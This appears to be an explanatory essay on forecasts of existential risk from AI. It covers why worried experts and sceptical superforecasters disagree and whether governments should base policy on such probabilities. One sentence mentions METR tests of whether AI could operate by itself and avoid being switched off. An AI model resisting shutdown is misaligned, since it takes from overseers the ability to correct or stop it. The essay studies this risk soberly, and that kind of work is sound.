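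Some estimates are much higher. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of "catastrophic" outcomes by 2030 if companies and governments took no further precautions. But an outcome could count as catastrophic if it did more than $100 billion of damage, even if nobody died. The White House estimated that the NotPetya cyberattack did about $10 billion of damage, so about ten such attacks would be enough. MIT's figures are therefore compatible with the panel's 0.08% to 1%.

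### Why didn't debate bring the two sides together?

80,000 Hours reports that in the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters both gave powerful AI about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. Their dates for AGI are now only three years apart. So the two groups didn't keep disagreeing about the risk because they disagreed about whether powerful AI was coming.

Misunderstanding was not the main reason for the disagreement either. In the institute's 2023 project with worried people and sceptics, each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Several of the worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to politicians and the public paying more attention to AI risk, which was unrelated to the debate.

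The two sides also looked for questions whose answers, by 2030, would change their minds. One of the best was what METR's tests would show about AI's ability to operate by itself, including whether it could avoid being switched off. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between them from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. Most of the disagreement was about things that no test before 2030 would settle. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to predict the future.

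General outlook seems to matter too, since people in the tournament who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear war. Selection may have widened the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement said that about half of the experts had dropped out, and that those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

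*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) suggests that some sceptics don't know the arguments. In its survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, and the least worried people knew the fewest such ideas. But worry could also lead people to read about the subject. The sceptics in the 2023 project typically spent 80 hours on the subject and hardly changed their views, so teaching sceptics the arguments would probably not persuade most of them.

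The two sides disagreed much less about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how soon AI could do such damage, and how bad it would be.

### Should governments use these numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to change society over decades, argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can usually defend a probability by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car crashes, or by calculating from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do with an asteroid's path. Nobody can do either for extinction caused by AI, which leaves only personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing such judgement as a number makes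 it look more solid than it is.

A good forecasting record doesn't solve the problem, because it takes hundreds of questions to show that someone is good at judging small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated disasters and another gives 0.01%. If the first is right, there is still about a 5% chance that none of the disasters happens. The results would start to clearly favour the second forecaster only after about that many questions with no disaster, and forecasts of human extinction can't be checked against that many cases.

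Narayanan and Kapoor also think that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a belief that reasonable people can reject. They prefer policies that make sense whether the risk is high or low. They object to treating guesses about an unprecedented event as measurements. Narayanan doesn't object to forecasting in general, since he launched the institute's panel with Murphy and colleagues.

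The usual reply is that a government can't avoid betting. If it does nothing because nobody can calculate the risk, it is acting as if the risk were low. Carlsmith makes a similar point about anyone who cares about the future and can influence it. He also thinks rough numbers are better than phrases like "significant risk", which one person might use for 1% and another for 40%.

Decisions need some estimate, as this reply shows, but it doesn't always have to be precise. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With more than eight billion people alive, that would save about five million lives on average if the sceptical reader's estimate of 0.6% is right, and about 130 million if the worried reader's 16% is right. Either figure would easily justify better security at AI companies and regular shutdown exercises. One of the sceptics in the 2023 project wrote that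 a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most people dying should lead to the same policy.

Anybody could abuse the same arithmetic to justify a burdensome rule by naming a probability too small for others to check, since even a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction means 800 deaths on average. The two readers would also disagree about a decades-long ban on advanced AI, because it would have large downsides, including the loss of lives that better medicines might have saved. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore strongest against measures with very large downsides, where the choice does depend on whose probability is right.
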